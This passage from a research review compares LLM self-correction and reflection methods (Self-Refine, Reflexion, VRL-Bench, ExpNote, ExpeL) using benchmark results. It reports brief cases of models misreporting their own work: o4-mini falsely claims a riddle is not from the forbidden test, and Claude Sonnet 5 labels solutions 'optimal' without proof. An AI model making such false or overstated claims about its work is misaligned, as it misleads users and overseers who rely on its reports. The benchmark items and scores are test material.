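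The general advice was to verify each step, check edge cases and make sure the answer addressed the question. Training with this advice led to slightly better scores than training with a reflection on a randomly chosen other problem, and much worse scores than training with the reflection on the same problem. The model had no reflection in its prompt when it was scored, so the results do not directly measure how much a reflection on one problem helps with another. Random pairing is also a harsh test, because a note on modular arithmetic can hardly help with the area of a triangle but might help with another problem about remainders.

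### Without an answer key, the scores fall

The near-zero result on mathematics left open whether better prompting or a stronger model would help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds, using prompts from earlier work on self-correction. In one condition, a program with the answer key ended the loop as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model's own review determined whether it kept its answer.

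| GPT-4, percentage correct | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| With an answer key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| No key, after one round | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| No key, after two rounds | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The GPT-4 tests used 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA. On GSM8K, the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195 with the answer key, but fell to 183 and then 178 without it.

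With the answer key, the score could not fall, and learning that an answer was wrong could help the model find the right one, as in Reflexion's question about the two singers. GPT-3.5, the weaker model in the test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA when the key was used. Each question has five options, so a program that guessed among the other four after a wrong answer would find the right one within two tries half the time, raising the score to about 88%. Reasoning about the mistake may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

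Without the answer key, models changed right answers to wrong ones. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it incorrectly identified a mistake, halved the number of days without justification and answered $37.50. Across GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

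The wording of the review request affects how much accuracy falls. "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" encourages the model to find some. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, a later model that began at 91.5% on GSM8K. When asked neutrally to verify its answer and explain, it scored 91.0% after each of the two rounds, a loss of one question in 200. None of the wordings improved accuracy.

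This also helps explain ChatGPT's constant approval in Self-Refine. One prompt led a model to accept almost everything, and another led a similar model to object to correct work. If a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the prompt can change how often it objects without making its objections more accurate.

Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with the simpler method of taking the most common of several independent answers. On GSM8K, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer, 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses, and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Majority voting needs no answer key or written criticism, but it only works where answers are short enough to count.

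### A requirement missing from the first prompt

Self-Refine had done much better on constrained generation, where a forgotten word is easy to spot. Huang and colleagues noticed that its first-draft prompt showed lists of words with matching sentences but didn't include an instruction to use every word. The model received this main requirement only after it had written a draft, through a feedback prompt about which words were missing.

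They added one instruction to the first prompt, to write a reasonable paragraph that included all of the words, and ran the experiment again.

| ChatGPT, percentage of words covered | First draft | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, Madaan and colleagues | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original prompt, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Prompt with the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

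A single call with the clearer prompt beat seven calls with the original one. Self-correction then lowered the score by almost seven points.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the new instruction asks for a paragraph, while the old examples showed a single sentence, and the 30 required words fit more easily into a paragraph. The revision prompt still asked for a better sentence, so some of the later drop may have come from the model shortening its text. The score also measures only coverage, so a paragraph that jumps between unrelated scenes can score well. Still, the result leaves little reason to credit the original gain to self-criticism.

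It also shows that the feedback had two parts. The first, "Use every word on the list", applied to all 200 inputs, so someone could have written it into the first prompt. The second, "The words 'animal' and 'ride' are missing", applied to one draft, and only this part needed a draft to criticise. The first part is a lesson with a large carry-over gain, but the Self-Refine algorithm has no way to move anything from F to D, so the model had to apply the lesson afresh to every input, after the mistake. Some later systems write such general feedback into the prompt automatically.

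The dialogue experiment had the same problem as constrained generation. Kamoi and colleagues criticise Self-Refine for using first-draft prompts whose instructions or examples do not match the task, while using suitable prompts for the correction. In the first dialogue prompt, for example, the list of "desired traits" describes an interesting response as one that "is not interesting" and an engaging one as "not very engaging". One of the prompt's example replies, to a question about why kebabs are special, is "That's just the way it is." The feedback prompt uses the same reply as an example of poor work, with a score of 17 out of 30, and the revision prompt shows how to improve it. Some of the large gain on dialogue may therefore come from repairing faults that the first prompt had encouraged.

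### What can be said for the method

Huang and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to reasoning. They accept that self-correction may help with style or safety, since a model can often detect that a reply is rude or inappropriate even when it cannot find an error in its own arithmetic. Madaan and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since their gains were clearest on tone and vividness and weakest on mathematics.

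Kamoi and colleagues describe another exception, for answers that a model can check piece by piece. For example, it is hard to produce a complete and correct list of politicians born in New York, but the model can check each person's birthplace separately. Constrained generation also fits this exception, because comparing a sentence with a word list is much easier than writing the sentence. They found no reliable evidence, up to 2024, that prompted self-criticism works in general.

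A defender could also reply that people often write poor prompts, and that a loop which fills in the missing requirements is useful to them whatever the reason it works. Kamoi and colleagues allow for this by separating the question of whether a model can improve on its best first answer from the question of whether the final output beats other methods. A weak initial prompt ruins the evidence on the first question but not necessarily on the second. In Self-Refine, though, the missing requirements came from researchers, who had written them into the feedback prompt, and not from the model's own reflection. Anyone able to write that feedback prompt could have put the requirements in the initial prompt instead.

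### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later results are mixed. Liu and colleagues applied repeated self-refinement to a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and report an average gain of 0.9 percentage points per round on AIME problems, or about a quarter of a problem on the 30-problem set. In another comparison in the same work, Self-Refine scored 65.0% after three rounds, compared with 45.0% for the model it started from, which is hard to reconcile with so small a gain per round. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the loop had an answer key.

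Yan, Qu and colleagues (*ReBeCA*, 2026) ran five rounds of Self-Refine on four Qwen3 models to find which features of the feedback affected the outcome. For mathematics, their analysis identified clarity in the second round and specificity in the fourth. They then used 50 AIME problems to test telling the models to stress clarity, specificity or both in those rounds.

| Problems solved out of 50 | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
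|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 1 | 12 | 19 | 21 |
| Clarity in round 2 | 1 | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| Specificity in round 4 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 21 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 19 | 23 |

The column headings give each model's size in billions of weights. Stressing specificity raised the average for all but the smallest model from 17.3 to 21.0 problems, but the whole gain came from the 4B model. The 1.7B model did slightly worse, and the 8B model did not change. This is weak evidence that specific feedback helps newer models in general. Yan and colleagues compared versions of the loop only with one another, so the experiment does not show whether any of them beat a single draft.

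A more basic question is why models miss their own errors. They may not know better, or they may know better and fail to use the knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by showing a model the same wrong answer in two ways. In one version, the error appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. The difference gives a measure of what Tsui calls the blind spot:

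blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's response) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

A model that recovers equally often in both versions scores 0, and one that recovers only from the user's error scores 1. In a simple example, the error is "1 + 1 = 3". The model explained at length that the answer was 2 when the user wrote this, but ended its response without a correction when the same words were in its own response.

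The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. It was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for its Claude Sonnet 4. Both Anthropic models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so these figures are not estimates for current frontier models.

This result may help to explain why results differ between set-ups. Huang and colleagues asked models to review an earlier answer in the same conversation, where it appeared as the model's own. Self-Refine puts the draft into a new prompt as a text to assess, which is more like the user's version in Tsui's test. If this explanation is right, Self-Refine's design avoids part of the blind spot, though none of these studies compared the two arrangements directly.

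Most of the errors in this benchmark were planted, and a model may find them easier to recognise than its own. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The test cannot show whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or had it and failed to use it. Presenting a draft as someone else's work would correct some answers, but probably only a small share.

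Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. One Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, run without extended reasoning, recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own response, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. The word gives no information about the error, yet it worked on both trivial sums and multi-step problems. This complicates the case for specific feedback, because a general prompt to look again may be enough when a model already has the knowledge to find its mistake. But every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the benchmark did not test the effect on correct answers. "Wait" might also make models abandon those, which is how the models tested by Huang and colleagues lost points.

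Reasoning models, which are trained on long solutions full of false starts and corrections, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. They often start to correct a planted error without being prompted, using a word like "Wait". Much of what Self-Refine did with separate calls can now happen inside a single response, which leaves less for an outer loop to add, though the corrections still concern only the case at hand.

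Training on such solutions can improve self-correction on other kinds of problems. Tsui trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model improved on mathematical problems because it had acquired a general habit of correcting itself.

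## VRL-Bench: reflection compared with simply trying again

Reflexion's published scores don't show how much its notes help beyond simply trying again. Bai and colleagues built VRL-Bench, a set of rules for running existing benchmarks, to measure this on newer models.

### Six attempts from a shared start

Each method gets up to six complete attempts at a case and stops at the first success. All methods share the first attempt. After each failure, the environment resets. The Reflexion agent then starts again with all the reflections it has written on that case in its prompt, while the plain-retry agent starts again without any. Both have the same limit on actions per attempt.

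The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and Z.AI's GLM-4.7-FlashX, all lightweight and run without extended reasoning. They attempted 640 MiniWoB cases (ten from each of 64 families of web-page exercise) and 100 WebShop requests. The table shows the percentage of cases solved within six attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Plain retries | Reflexion | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
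| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | +1.6 | −0.6 to +4.1 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | +3.4 | −0.3 to +8.1 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | −1.3 | −3.3 to +0.8 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | +6 | 0 to +12 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | +16 | +8 to +25 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | −4 | −12 to +4 |

Reflexion scored higher than plain retries for two of the models on both benchmarks, and lower for GLM-4.7-FlashX on both. The interval clearly excludes zero only for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where Reflexion solved 19 requests that plain retries missed and failed on 3 that plain retries solved.

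A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefit of reflection. GLM-4.7-FlashX solved 33 of the 100 shopping requests at the first attempt and 46 by the end with Reflexion, a gain of 13 points, but it gained 17 with plain retries. GPT-5.4 nano went from 28 to 55 with Reflexion, and plain retries alone would have brought 11 of those 27 points.

The comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano processed about 78,500 tokens (words or fragments of words) per request with Reflexion and 21,700 with plain retries. Where an attempt takes little computation, it may be fairer to compare Reflexion with a larger number of plain retries, but VRL-Bench stops at six.

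Bai and colleagues also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, two methods for carrying lessons between tasks, in versions that learned only from failures on the current case. ACE scored higher than plain retries in five of the six settings, and Dynamic Cheatsheet did so in two.

### The same request again, or a fresh exercise

After a failure, WebShop repeats the same request in the same shop, while MiniWoB draws a new case from the same family. A login exercise, for instance, has a different username and password the next time, so a note about the last case can help only if it also applies to the new one.

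Reflexion's average advantage over plain retries was 1.2 points on MiniWoB and 6 points on WebShop. This is the pattern to expect if the notes mostly record details of one case, which no longer apply when the case changes.

It is only a hint, though, because MiniWoB left less room for improvement. The models solved 62% to 75% of its cases at the first attempt, compared with 28% to 39% of the WebShop requests. Among the cases that failed at first, Reflexion recovered an average of 4 percentage points more than plain retries on MiniWoB and 9 points more on WebShop, which reduces the difference between the two benchmarks from fivefold to twofold. The WebShop average also depends largely on GPT-5.4 nano.

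The baselines differ too. Plain retries recovered about half of the failures on MiniWoB, where a retry may draw an easier case, compared with 10% to 25% on WebShop. Shopping is also a different kind of task from filling in a small form. A cleaner test would use only MiniWoB and compare notes used on the same case with notes used on a fresh one.

### Hiding the notes some of the time

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on two of Reflexion's original benchmarks and varied how often the agent saw its reflections. It saw them always in one condition and never in another. In the other three, the agent wrote a reflection after each failure as usual, but a random draw before each new attempt determined whether its prompt included its reflections. All five conditions shared the same first attempts.

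| How often the notes were hidden | HotpotQA, % solved after 5 attempts | ALFWorld, % solved after 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 76.1 |
| 25% of the time | 45 | 81.3 |
| 50% of the time | 49 | 77.6 |
| 75% of the time | 46 | 76.1 |
| Always | 50 | 74.6 |

Final scores did not rise steadily as the notes were shown more often. The best ALFWorld result came from hiding the notes a quarter of the time. It beat having no notes by 6.7 points, but the interval runs from −2.2 to +15.7. Averaged over all six attempts, the lead was 7.1 points, and the lower end of its interval was just above zero.

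The final scores show little of the lead that notes gave in earlier attempts. With its notes always in view, the ALFWorld agent had solved 76.1% of the cases by the third attempt and solved no more after that. Without notes, it had solved 67.2% by then, but it kept solving more and nearly caught up. On HotpotQA, notes gave a lead of one or two points at the second, third and fourth attempts, but the lead was gone by the fifth.

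Despite their near-tie on ALFWorld, the two agents also differed on many individual cases. The agent that always saw its notes solved 15 cases that the agent without notes missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that notes open some routes to a solution and close others. But chance could account for much of the difference, because two runs without any notes would also solve somewhat different cases. Running the same condition twice would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

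The notes did change the agent's behavior. On ALFWorld, it exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 11% of attempts with notes and 38% without them. No exact repeat succeeded. But avoiding a repeat was usually not enough, since only about one in five of the attempts that did something new succeeded.

In VRL-Bench, plain retries recovered 14 of the 64 HotpotQA questions that the agent had failed at first, whereas they had recovered none for Shinn and colleagues. The models and settings were different, but recovering 14 questions in the original GPT-4 run with Wikipedia search would have exceeded Reflexion's entire gain of 12.

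### One failure, several explanations

Bai and colleagues explain the mixed results by observing that a failed attempt "does not determine a unique repair". In one WebShop case, the agent bought a kosher sea salt and scored 0.5, so the purchase met part of the request. The agent could not tell from the score whether it had picked the wrong product, size or option, or needed a different search. The Reflexion agent reopened and bought the same salt in each of its five remaining attempts.

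An agent that writes a diagnosis bases its later attempts on one explanation. This saves time if the explanation is right, but if it is wrong, the agent uses up its attempts on the wrong repair, while an agent without notes may find another route by chance.

This can give reflection an early lead that later disappears. As an invented example, suppose that a written diagnosis is right half the time, that the agent always follows it and never revises it, and that a right diagnosis always leads to success. Reflection then solves 50% of the failed cases at the next attempt and none afterwards. If a fresh attempt without notes has a 15% chance of success, plain retries solve 15% at the next attempt, but 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, within five. Real agents do revise their notes, so the actual curves are less extreme.

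Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined logs of earlier Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 ALFWorld cases that had needed a reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. On one HumanEval problem, the agent wrote nine reflections blaming the way its function updated two bounds, but never identified the input that made the function loop forever. The cases with repetitive reflections took 7.6 attempts on average and the others took 1.5, though a hard case also gives an agent more chances to repeat itself.

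Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 cases, wiping the memory before every attempt. Fourteen remained unsolved after ten attempts. The other two, which had taken seven and eight attempts with notes, were solved on the first attempt, and the researchers conclude that the notes had done harm. But the original runs also began without notes, so memory cannot explain a difference on the first attempt. Their most striking finding, that the agents never named the right object in their 121 reflections on these cases, is also doubtful. According to their results, one agent solved a case about a mug after writing 14 notes about a tomato, which may mean that the logs and the case labels do not match.

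Diagnosis is harder when a mistake has no visible effect until later. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents puzzles in which a legal move can make a level unsolvable without warning. When the agents learned that this had happened, they restarted, and most made the level unsolvable again, with or without a memory of the failed attempt.

Reflections are case-bound partly because they store facts that are true in only one room, and partly because the diagnosis of a failure is uncertain. A single failure cannot show whether its cause is general or specific to that case. "This salt is the wrong product" and "compare several products before buying" both fit the failed purchase, but only the second could help with the next request. When the agent retries the same case, the environment tests its guess. If the agent applies the guess to other cases instead, it may be following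 a false, untested rule. It would need to compare several cases to find out which explanation holds beyond the first.

To remedy the same-case problem, Bai and colleagues propose VEX². After each failure, a language model reads the record of all failed attempts, writes several alternative plans and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one case, the agent had to buy a foundation in the shade MN4, and its first purchase failed although it had selected that shade. The model gave three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the same one, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded with a different product in the same shade.

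VEX² scored higher than plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points on WebShop, and four of the six intervals lie above zero. Its advantage over Reflexion was less consistent, and the two were only one point apart for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop. VEX² also starts every new case with an empty memory, so its WebShop gains come from retrying the same case.

### Advice that names the rule but not the mistake

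Even correct advice may not help. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any of them found a fault.

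All eight models improved. On average, 23% of the questions were valid at first and 44% after a second attempt at the failed ones. Questions that had already passed stayed in the count, so the score could not fall. The average covers four ways of making the second attempt, a plain retry and three kinds of reflection. The plain retry did about as well as two of the kinds of reflection. The third, in which the model explained its failure, did best overall, but its advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

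Weatherhead and colleagues found that 484 of 567 failed second attempts, or 85%, fell into the same category of failure as the first attempt. A few categories accounted for most failures, so even random draws from the same mix would have matched about 75% of the time. The share of repeats was 89% after plain retries and 84% or 85% after each kind of reflection, so writing about a failure did little to prevent another like it.

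OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area each day. It wrote that it must not copy from the test and falsely claimed that the riddle was not part of it. On its second attempt it chose the same riddle with the same justification. To follow the rule, the model needed to know that this riddle was on the test. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones might recognise more of the forbidden items.

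### When the feedback names the defect

If uncertain diagnosis limits reflection, it should work better where the environment gives more information about what went wrong. Software is a good domain for checking this, because a failed test gives the agent an error message and a line number.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed bug fixes by GPT-5.4 mini in real Python projects. Plain retries fixed 29.8% of the bugs. Retries with a lesson the model had written about the failure fixed 37.2%, and retries with the record of the failed attempt fixed 39.2%. Neither gain over plain retries was statistically significant. The lesson did slightly worse than the record it summarised, by 1.7 points with an interval from −8.7 to +4.9. This does not support Shinn and colleagues' finding that a reflection adds 8 points to a raw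 trajectory, though the interval allows a smaller benefit.

The plain retry was at a disadvantage because its prompt was identical to that of the first attempt. 31% of plain retries ended without changing any Python file, compared with 18% of retries given a lesson and 14% of those given the full record. In a follow-up, Ye and colleagues told the model in some retries only that an earlier attempt had failed, which made no significant difference. Finding the right place in the code was not the main obstacle either. In 93% of cases the lesson named a file that the real fix changes, but almost every retry that edited anything edited such a file, with or without a lesson. The bug itself mattered far more than the kind of memory, and 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved in all five conditions of the study.

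Reflection did much better in *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which 12 current frontier GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting ordered widths from as few pieces of stock as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed algorithm, finish within 60 seconds and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, read each program and rejected it if it did not really use the algorithm or claimed more than it had proved.

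Of the 972 first attempts, 853 succeeded and 119 failed. The model retried each failure in two ways. In one, it started afresh. In the other, it read its failed program, the output and the judge's reasons, wrote advice, and then received the old program together with that advice.

| Problems solved out of 972 | Plain retries | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 attempt | 853 | 853 |
| After 2 attempts | 920 | 947 |
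| After 3 attempts | 936 | 963 |
| After 10 attempts | 963 | 970 |

One retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119 failures, compared with 67 for one plain retry. Plain retries needed ten attempts to solve as many problems as reflection solved in three. By then, reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 problems to 7, partly because almost no problems were left to solve.

The benefit of reflection depended on what the feedback contained. When the judge had rejected a program and given the reason, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a program worked but missed the target, the feedback included only that fact, and the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 25 of 64 cases (39%). Plain retries had the same overall success rate, although they followed a different mix of failures.

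Cheng and colleagues point out that their design does not separate the value of the advice from that of the old program, which the plain retries did not receive. Much of the diagnosis also came from outside, since a strong model had already written down what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 alone accounts for 17 of the 27 problems in reflection's lead after two attempts. It often labelled a solution "optimal" when its program had shown only that no better one existed among the options it had generated. If such programs count as successes whenever their results were good enough, the lead falls to 8 problems.

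Claude Sonnet 5 made this mistake in 26 of its first attempts. In one cutting problem, its first program used 87 pieces of stock, and the judge rejected the label. The model wrote advice about this, and its second program returned the same 87 pieces with a check that justified the label. When the model simply retried, it repeated the mistake in all ten attempts. With small changes, the advice would have applied to most of the other problems where the model made this mistake, and the original instructions already contained the rule behind it. But each problem started with an empty memory, so the model made the mistake again on the next one and needed the same correction.

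## ExpNote and ExpeL: lessons written for other cases

An agent that kept its advice for later problems might not need the same correction twice. In 2023, researchers built two systems to do this, ExpNote and ExpeL. Each collects lessons on one set of cases and then gets a single attempt at each new case, so its scores measure carry-over gain, which the Reflexion and Self-Refine experiments did not measure. The agents in both systems ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons between kinds of memory are still informative.

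### A rule stored under a key

Sun and colleagues designed ExpNote because they thought methods such as Reflexion and Self-Refine don't make their criticism abstract enough to use in other cases.

In ExpNote's training stage, the model answers a question and then sees the correct answer. It can take up to four more steps to think about the result and write notes. Each note has a key (a few words to find it by) and a value (the lesson itself). The model writes notes after both right and wrong answers.

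In the test stage, a program compares the words of a new question with the stored keys and copies up to three matching notes into the prompt. The model gets one attempt and no signal about whether it was right. In simplified notation:

*e* ∼ p(· | *x*, *ŷ*, *y*)

*ŷ*′ ∼ p(· | *x*′, *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃)

In the first line, the model writes a note *e* after seeing a training question *x*, its own answer *ŷ* and the correct answer *y*. In the second, it answers a new question *x*′ with three notes in its prompt, whereas the formula for Reflexion had only one input, *x*.

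Sun and colleagues' main example comes from CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations. The model stored a rule under the key "daughter, married", which says that a person's daughter is also their spouse's daughter. The rule doesn't account for stepdaughters, but it names no specific people, so it can help with any puzzle that combines the two relations.

The other three test sets involve finding and labelling a medical term in a tweet about COVID (METS-CoV), choosing the emoji that best fits a sentence, and joining letters from different words. Sun and colleagues created the last of these, LETS, in which, for example, the fifth letter of "sleep", the second of "official" and the fifth of "neglect" make "pfe". The model trained on about 200 cases for each of the first two sets and about 100 for each of the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 new cases from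 each set.

| Method | Family relations | Medical terms | Emoji | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 44 | 61 | 47 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 40 | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Reflexion with a perfect success signal | 54 | 62 | 71 | 68 |
| ExpNote | 61 | 66 | 74 | 89 |

Reflexion had an advantage in this comparison. Its usual rule for detecting failure, which relies on repeated actions, does not work on single questions, so Sun and colleagues let it try again whenever its answer was wrong. ExpNote still scored higher on all four sets. But with 100 cases, each score has a standard error of about five points, and only the 21-point lead on letters is clearly larger than chance variation.

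The signal alone could also raise the score considerably. The emoji questions that Sun and colleagues print have four options. If chain-of-thought prompting gets 54 right, and the model makes one random guess among the other three options after each wrong answer, it should reach about 69. Reflexion reached 71, so its notes may have added little on that set. ExpNote scored slightly higher than Reflexion without any signal on the test questions, but it needed the correct answers to all its training questions, which Reflexion did not use.

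### Rules compared with the cases behind them

Sun and colleagues tested whether the written rules worked better than showing the model the old solved cases. They kept the same retrieval but replaced each note with the original question and its correct answer. They also tried using only the notes from right answers, or only those from wrong ones.

| What the model retrieved | Family relations | Medical terms | Emoji | Letters |
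|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 49 | 57 | 50 |
| Original questions and answers | 49 | 59 | 58 | 51 |
| Notes from right answers | 51 | 56 | 66 | 64 |
| Notes from wrong answers | 55 | 52 | 60 | 71 |
| All notes | 61 | 66 | 74 | 89 |

This is a cleaner comparison than the one with Reflexion, because the retrieved material in both conditions came from the same training cases. Scores were 7 to 38 points higher with the notes than with the original cases on every set. Averaged over all 400 test questions, they were 72.5% with notes and 54.3% with the original cases, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

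The original cases were at a disadvantage because they included only a question and an answer. The model had to work out again why the answer was right, whereas the note already explained this. A full record of a successful attempt would also have included the reasoning, and in some later experiments such records work about as well as written lessons.

Notes from right answers worked better than notes from wrong ones on two datasets and worse on the other two. Reflexion writes nothing after a success, because that case is then finished. An agent that will face other cases can also learn from a success, for instance by recording which emoji turned out to mean regret.

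Many of ExpNote's notes are particular facts, like the position of a lamp, rather than general rules. The emoji notes are dictionary entries such as "this face indicates a sentiment of regret", and 20 of them raised the score from 57 to 74. The medical notes are mostly labels, such as that PTSD counts as a disease. These facts carry over because the same emoji and terms appear in later cases. The letter puzzles draw all their words from one list of 100, so a note about one word could help with many puzzles. Whether a fact is case-bound therefore depends on what the next case has in common with the last, as well as on how general the wording is.

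The notes could also be wrong. In the PTSD case, the model had labelled the condition a symptom when the accepted label was disease. It stored the correction and a second note, that "symptom" is not a desired entity. The second note does not follow from the mistake, and if the model took it to mean that symptoms don't count, it would often make mistakes, since symptoms are one of the four things it has to find. The program later retrieved this note for a tweet that joked about flatulence as a symptom of COVID. The model repeated the note but still correctly answered "flatulence, symptom", perhaps because it took the note to be about the word "symptom" in the tweet.

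Sun and colleagues found that notes corrected about half of the answers the model got wrong without them, and turned a few right answers into wrong ones. On the family puzzles, accuracy kept rising as the number of training cases grew from 0 to 200.

They expect the method to work less well for tasks such as summarising and creative writing, where "the cases share little common knowledge or rules". Several of Self-Refine's tasks are similar. A comment on one dialogue reply may be of no use for the next, however well a model rewrites the comment.

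### ExpeL: a list of rules that the model votes on

ExpNote writes each note after a single question. ExpeL, which is applied to agents that act over many steps, compares several attempts before it writes anything.

The agent first practises on a set of training cases, using Reflexion to retry each case up to three times. The system stores every attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. The retries produce more successes to learn from, as well as pairs in which a failed attempt is followed by a successful one on the same case.

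A second model, GPT-4, then reads this material in two forms. One is a failed and a successful attempt at the same case, which shows what made the difference. The other is a group of four or eight successes on different cases, which may have good habits in common. Each time, GPT-4 also receives the current list of rules and can make up to four changes to it:

- ADD puts a new rule on the list with a count of two.
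- EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by one.
- UPVOTE raises a rule's count by one.
- DOWNVOTE lowers a rule's count by one, and the program deletes the rule when its count reaches zero.

The prompt tells GPT-4 to keep the rules general and not to mention particular attempts. The counter is meant to protect the list from a misleading example, because a successful attempt can include bad moves. But the votes reflect only GPT-4's judgment, and no step checks whether a rule raises the agent's score. The instructions limit DOWNVOTE to rules that contradict or duplicate others, so a false rule could stay on the list because no other rule covers the same subject.

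The agent gets one attempt at each new case. It receives the whole list of rules and a few of its own successful attempts at the most similar training cases. The researchers trained on half of each benchmark's cases and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Percentage solved | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 28 | 40 |
| Rules only | 36 | 50 |
| Similar successful attempts only | 31 | 55 |
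| ExpeL, both | 39 | 59 |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 40 | 54 |

ExpeL did about as well on HotpotQA with one attempt as Reflexion did with four, and slightly better on ALFWorld. This is a good argument for learning in advance where retries are impossible. But the results may partly reflect the difference in models, because GPT-4 wrote ExpeL's rules while GPT-3.5 wrote Reflexion's notes. When GPT-3.5 wrote the rules instead, ExpeL's score on HotpotQA fell to 32.

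ExpeL's scores come from old attempts as well as rules. On ALFWorld, the old attempts contributed more than the rules. Adding rules to them raised the score from 54.5% to 59.0%, or six more of the 134 cases. On HotpotQA, the rules mattered more. The researchers suggest that ALFWorld's household goals depend on exact sequences of actions, which an agent can copy from an example, while HotpotQA's questions vary so much that general advice on searching is more useful.

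An agent can use lessons from other cases and also retry the cases it fails. When the ExpeL agent used Reflexion on the ALFWorld cases it had failed, its success rate rose from 59.0% to 64.2% after three retries. The rate for an agent that started without lessons rose from 40.3% to 54.4%. Lessons from other cases and notes on the present one seem to help in partly different ways, although the agent with lessons had less room to improve.

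### What the rules contain

One of the ALFWorld rules is that the agent should consider what an item is for when looking for it, and that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. In one case, the agent without memory ran out of steps searching countertops, cabinets and drawers. With the rule in its prompt, the agent started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one. The rule applies to kitchens the agent has never seen, unlike a note that the pan is on stove burner 2.

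On their own, the rules did not help with goals like the one with the mug and the desk lamp. The published list has no rule about holding the object while turning on the lamp. The closest rule is to interact physically with an item and not just think about examining it. The agent solved none of the cases in this family with rules alone or without memory, 17% with old successes alone, and 39% with both. Results for heating goals were similar, at 13% without memory, 12% with rules and 43% with old successes. The six families average only about 22 cases each, so these figures are rough, but GPT-4's general rules seem to have left out the step the agent most needed.

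A HotpotQA rule shows a different limit. It tells the agent to consider, after several failed searches, that the answer may be in what it has already read. The researchers noticed that agents with this rule gave their best guess, while the agent without memory often answered "unknown". Guessing helps on a benchmark that scores a wrong answer no lower than a blank one. Where wrong answers do harm, the same rule could make the agent worse.

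Some rules only repeat the assignment. The WebShop list, for example, includes several slightly different reminders to check that the product matches the request and the budget. These may help a weak model that tends to forget the instructions, but an agent doesn't need experience to learn them.

### From HotpotQA to fact-checking

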